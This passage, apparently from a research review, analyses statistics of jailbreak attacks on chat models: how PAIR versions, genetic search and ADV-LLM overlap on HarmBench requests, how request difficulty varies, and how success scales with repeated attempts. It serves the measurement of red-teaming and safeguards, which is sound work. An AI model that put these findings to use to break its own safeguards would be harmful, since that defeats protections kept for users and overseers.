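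The 50% figure could come from a success chance of about 0.7% on every request, or from a much higher chance on half of them and no chance on the rest, so it doesn't show how much the chance varies between requests. The number of successful answers for each request would distinguish these cases.

### Overlap between attacks

Published figures on overlap between attacks on chat models are usually not corrected for chance. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) report union coverage, the share of requests that at least one version of an attack breaks. They tested three versions of PAIR on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with one to three rounds per request. The last column of the table is calculated from their success rates.

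| Model | Rounds | Success rates of the three versions | Union coverage | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 93% | 96% |

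Maple and colleagues conclude that the three versions are complementary because together they succeed on far more requests than the best single version does. That is a good reason to test all three, but independent attacks would have covered even more requests. After three rounds, about twice as many requests survived all three versions as independence would predict, so the versions tend to fail on the same requests. After one round, the results are almost exactly what independence would predict. This pattern would arise if some requests were harder to break than others, since the effect of those differences on overlap grows with the number of attempts.

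The successes of different versions of a second attack also overlap more than chance would predict. On Llama-3.1-8B, 36 versions each succeeded on an average of 2.7% of requests, and at least one version succeeded on 43%. If their successes had been independent, that second figure would have been at least 62%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) are an exception because they correct for chance agreement. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, they tested Vicuna-7B with a genetic search and with an attack that used a language model to write the prompts. They ran each attack three times on the same 100 requests. The genetic search succeeded on 222 of the 300 attempts and the model-driven attack on 67, with 61 successes in common.

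The genetic search therefore succeeded on 91% of the requests that the model-driven attack broke, but chance alone would give 74%. Kappa is 0.12, and the unequal success rates limit it to 0.18. Alotaibi and Ahmed use phi, the ordinary correlation between two lists of yes-or-no results, which is also 0 for chance agreement. From these counts, phi is 0.21, and its maximum is 0.32. The attacks agree more than chance would predict, but well below the maximum that their success rates allow. The genetic search also had a budget about 30 times as large, which probably explains why it broke so many requests that the other attack didn't.

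Randomness within each attack lowers the agreement further. Two runs of the genetic search had an average phi of 0.62, compared with 0.30 for two runs of the model-driven attack. Two runs of the model-driven attack therefore agree only a little more than a run of it agrees with a run of the genetic search. Researchers could largely ignore this problem in image studies, but with chat models they need repeated runs to tell whether two attacks consistently succeed on different requests or whether their results just vary from run to run.

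The judge contributed less of this randomness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same judge grade identical answers twice, using a majority vote each time, phi averaged 0.93. Two different judges agreed less, with kappas between 0.33 and 0.59. But if one judge consistently misgrades answers to certain requests, it will make attacks appear to agree on those requests, as shared search errors do for images.

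### How unequal are the requests?

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the variation in success came from the requests. They fitted a statistical model that gives each request its own difficulty, using results from Vicuna alone and behind seven safeguards. For the genetic search, differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance on the statistical model's underlying scale. A request one standard deviation easier to attack than average had about 15 times the average request's odds of success. The share of variance was 39% for the model-driven attack on Vicuna and 50% for the genetic search on Llama 2, so how much the request matters depends on the attack and the target.

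*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. For most of the models, the average of this chance across requests shrinks much more slowly, because a small group of requests has a tiny chance of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B had no such group. The attack succeeded on every request within the allotted attempts, and the average success rate rose much faster.

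Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. If the distribution has parameters α and β (this α is unrelated to the true success rate above), then for large K

ASR@K ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · K^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have success chances close to zero, so ASR@K rises slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average chance is 9%, and 100 attempts break about 74% of requests. If every request had a 9% chance, 100 attempts would break nearly all of them.

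The chance that an attack succeeds is hardest to measure for the requests that are hardest to attack. If a request has a success chance of 0.2% per attempt, 100 attempts will usually produce no success, giving an observed rate of zero. Yet 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, using the observed rates from 100 attempts to predict ASR@1000 gave an average error of 12 percentage points, which their method reduced to 1.7. A ranking of requests by observed success will therefore contain many ties at zero between requests with quite different success chances, so it cannot show which of them are the most robust.

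The spread also depends on the attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than simple text changes on the first attempt, but a lower one by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of the requests and the text changes on 93%. So for at least 17% of all requests, only the text changes succeeded, and for at least 67%, both attacks did.

How often a request gets an unsafe answer without an attack may be a poor guide to how often it gets one under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports how often models gave unsafe answers in each category of harm. For unmodified requests, the rate ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, it ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7%, and the rate for sexual content fell to 17.7%. These rates are averages, so requests within a category could still differ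 widely.

### Different safeguards and models

Attacks tend to succeed on the same requests when the safeguard changes, but this is weaker evidence of a shared order of difficulty than it seems. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search separately against each safeguard on Vicuna. Phi between pairs of safeguards was 0.49 to 0.65, excluding a guard model that blocked almost everything. Two runs with no safeguard agreed about as much. Four of the seven safeguards let nearly all the attack prompts through and returned Vicuna's own answers, so much of the agreement comes from attacking what was in effect the same model.

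Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 requests and drew 10 answers from each model for every combination. They called the average of the judge's ratings strength and used the highest rating to show whether any answer succeeded. Strength on one model predicted success on another better when the two models represented ordinary text similarly. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, which resembles the pattern within families of image classifiers.

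These results do not distinguish the effect of the request from that of the strategy, because each prompt combines the two. If some strategies worked better on every model, one model's results would predict another's even if all the requests were equally hard to attack. Comparing the rankings of the 313 requests across models, within each strategy, would separate the two effects. Comparing strategies on one model would show whether they work best on the same requests.
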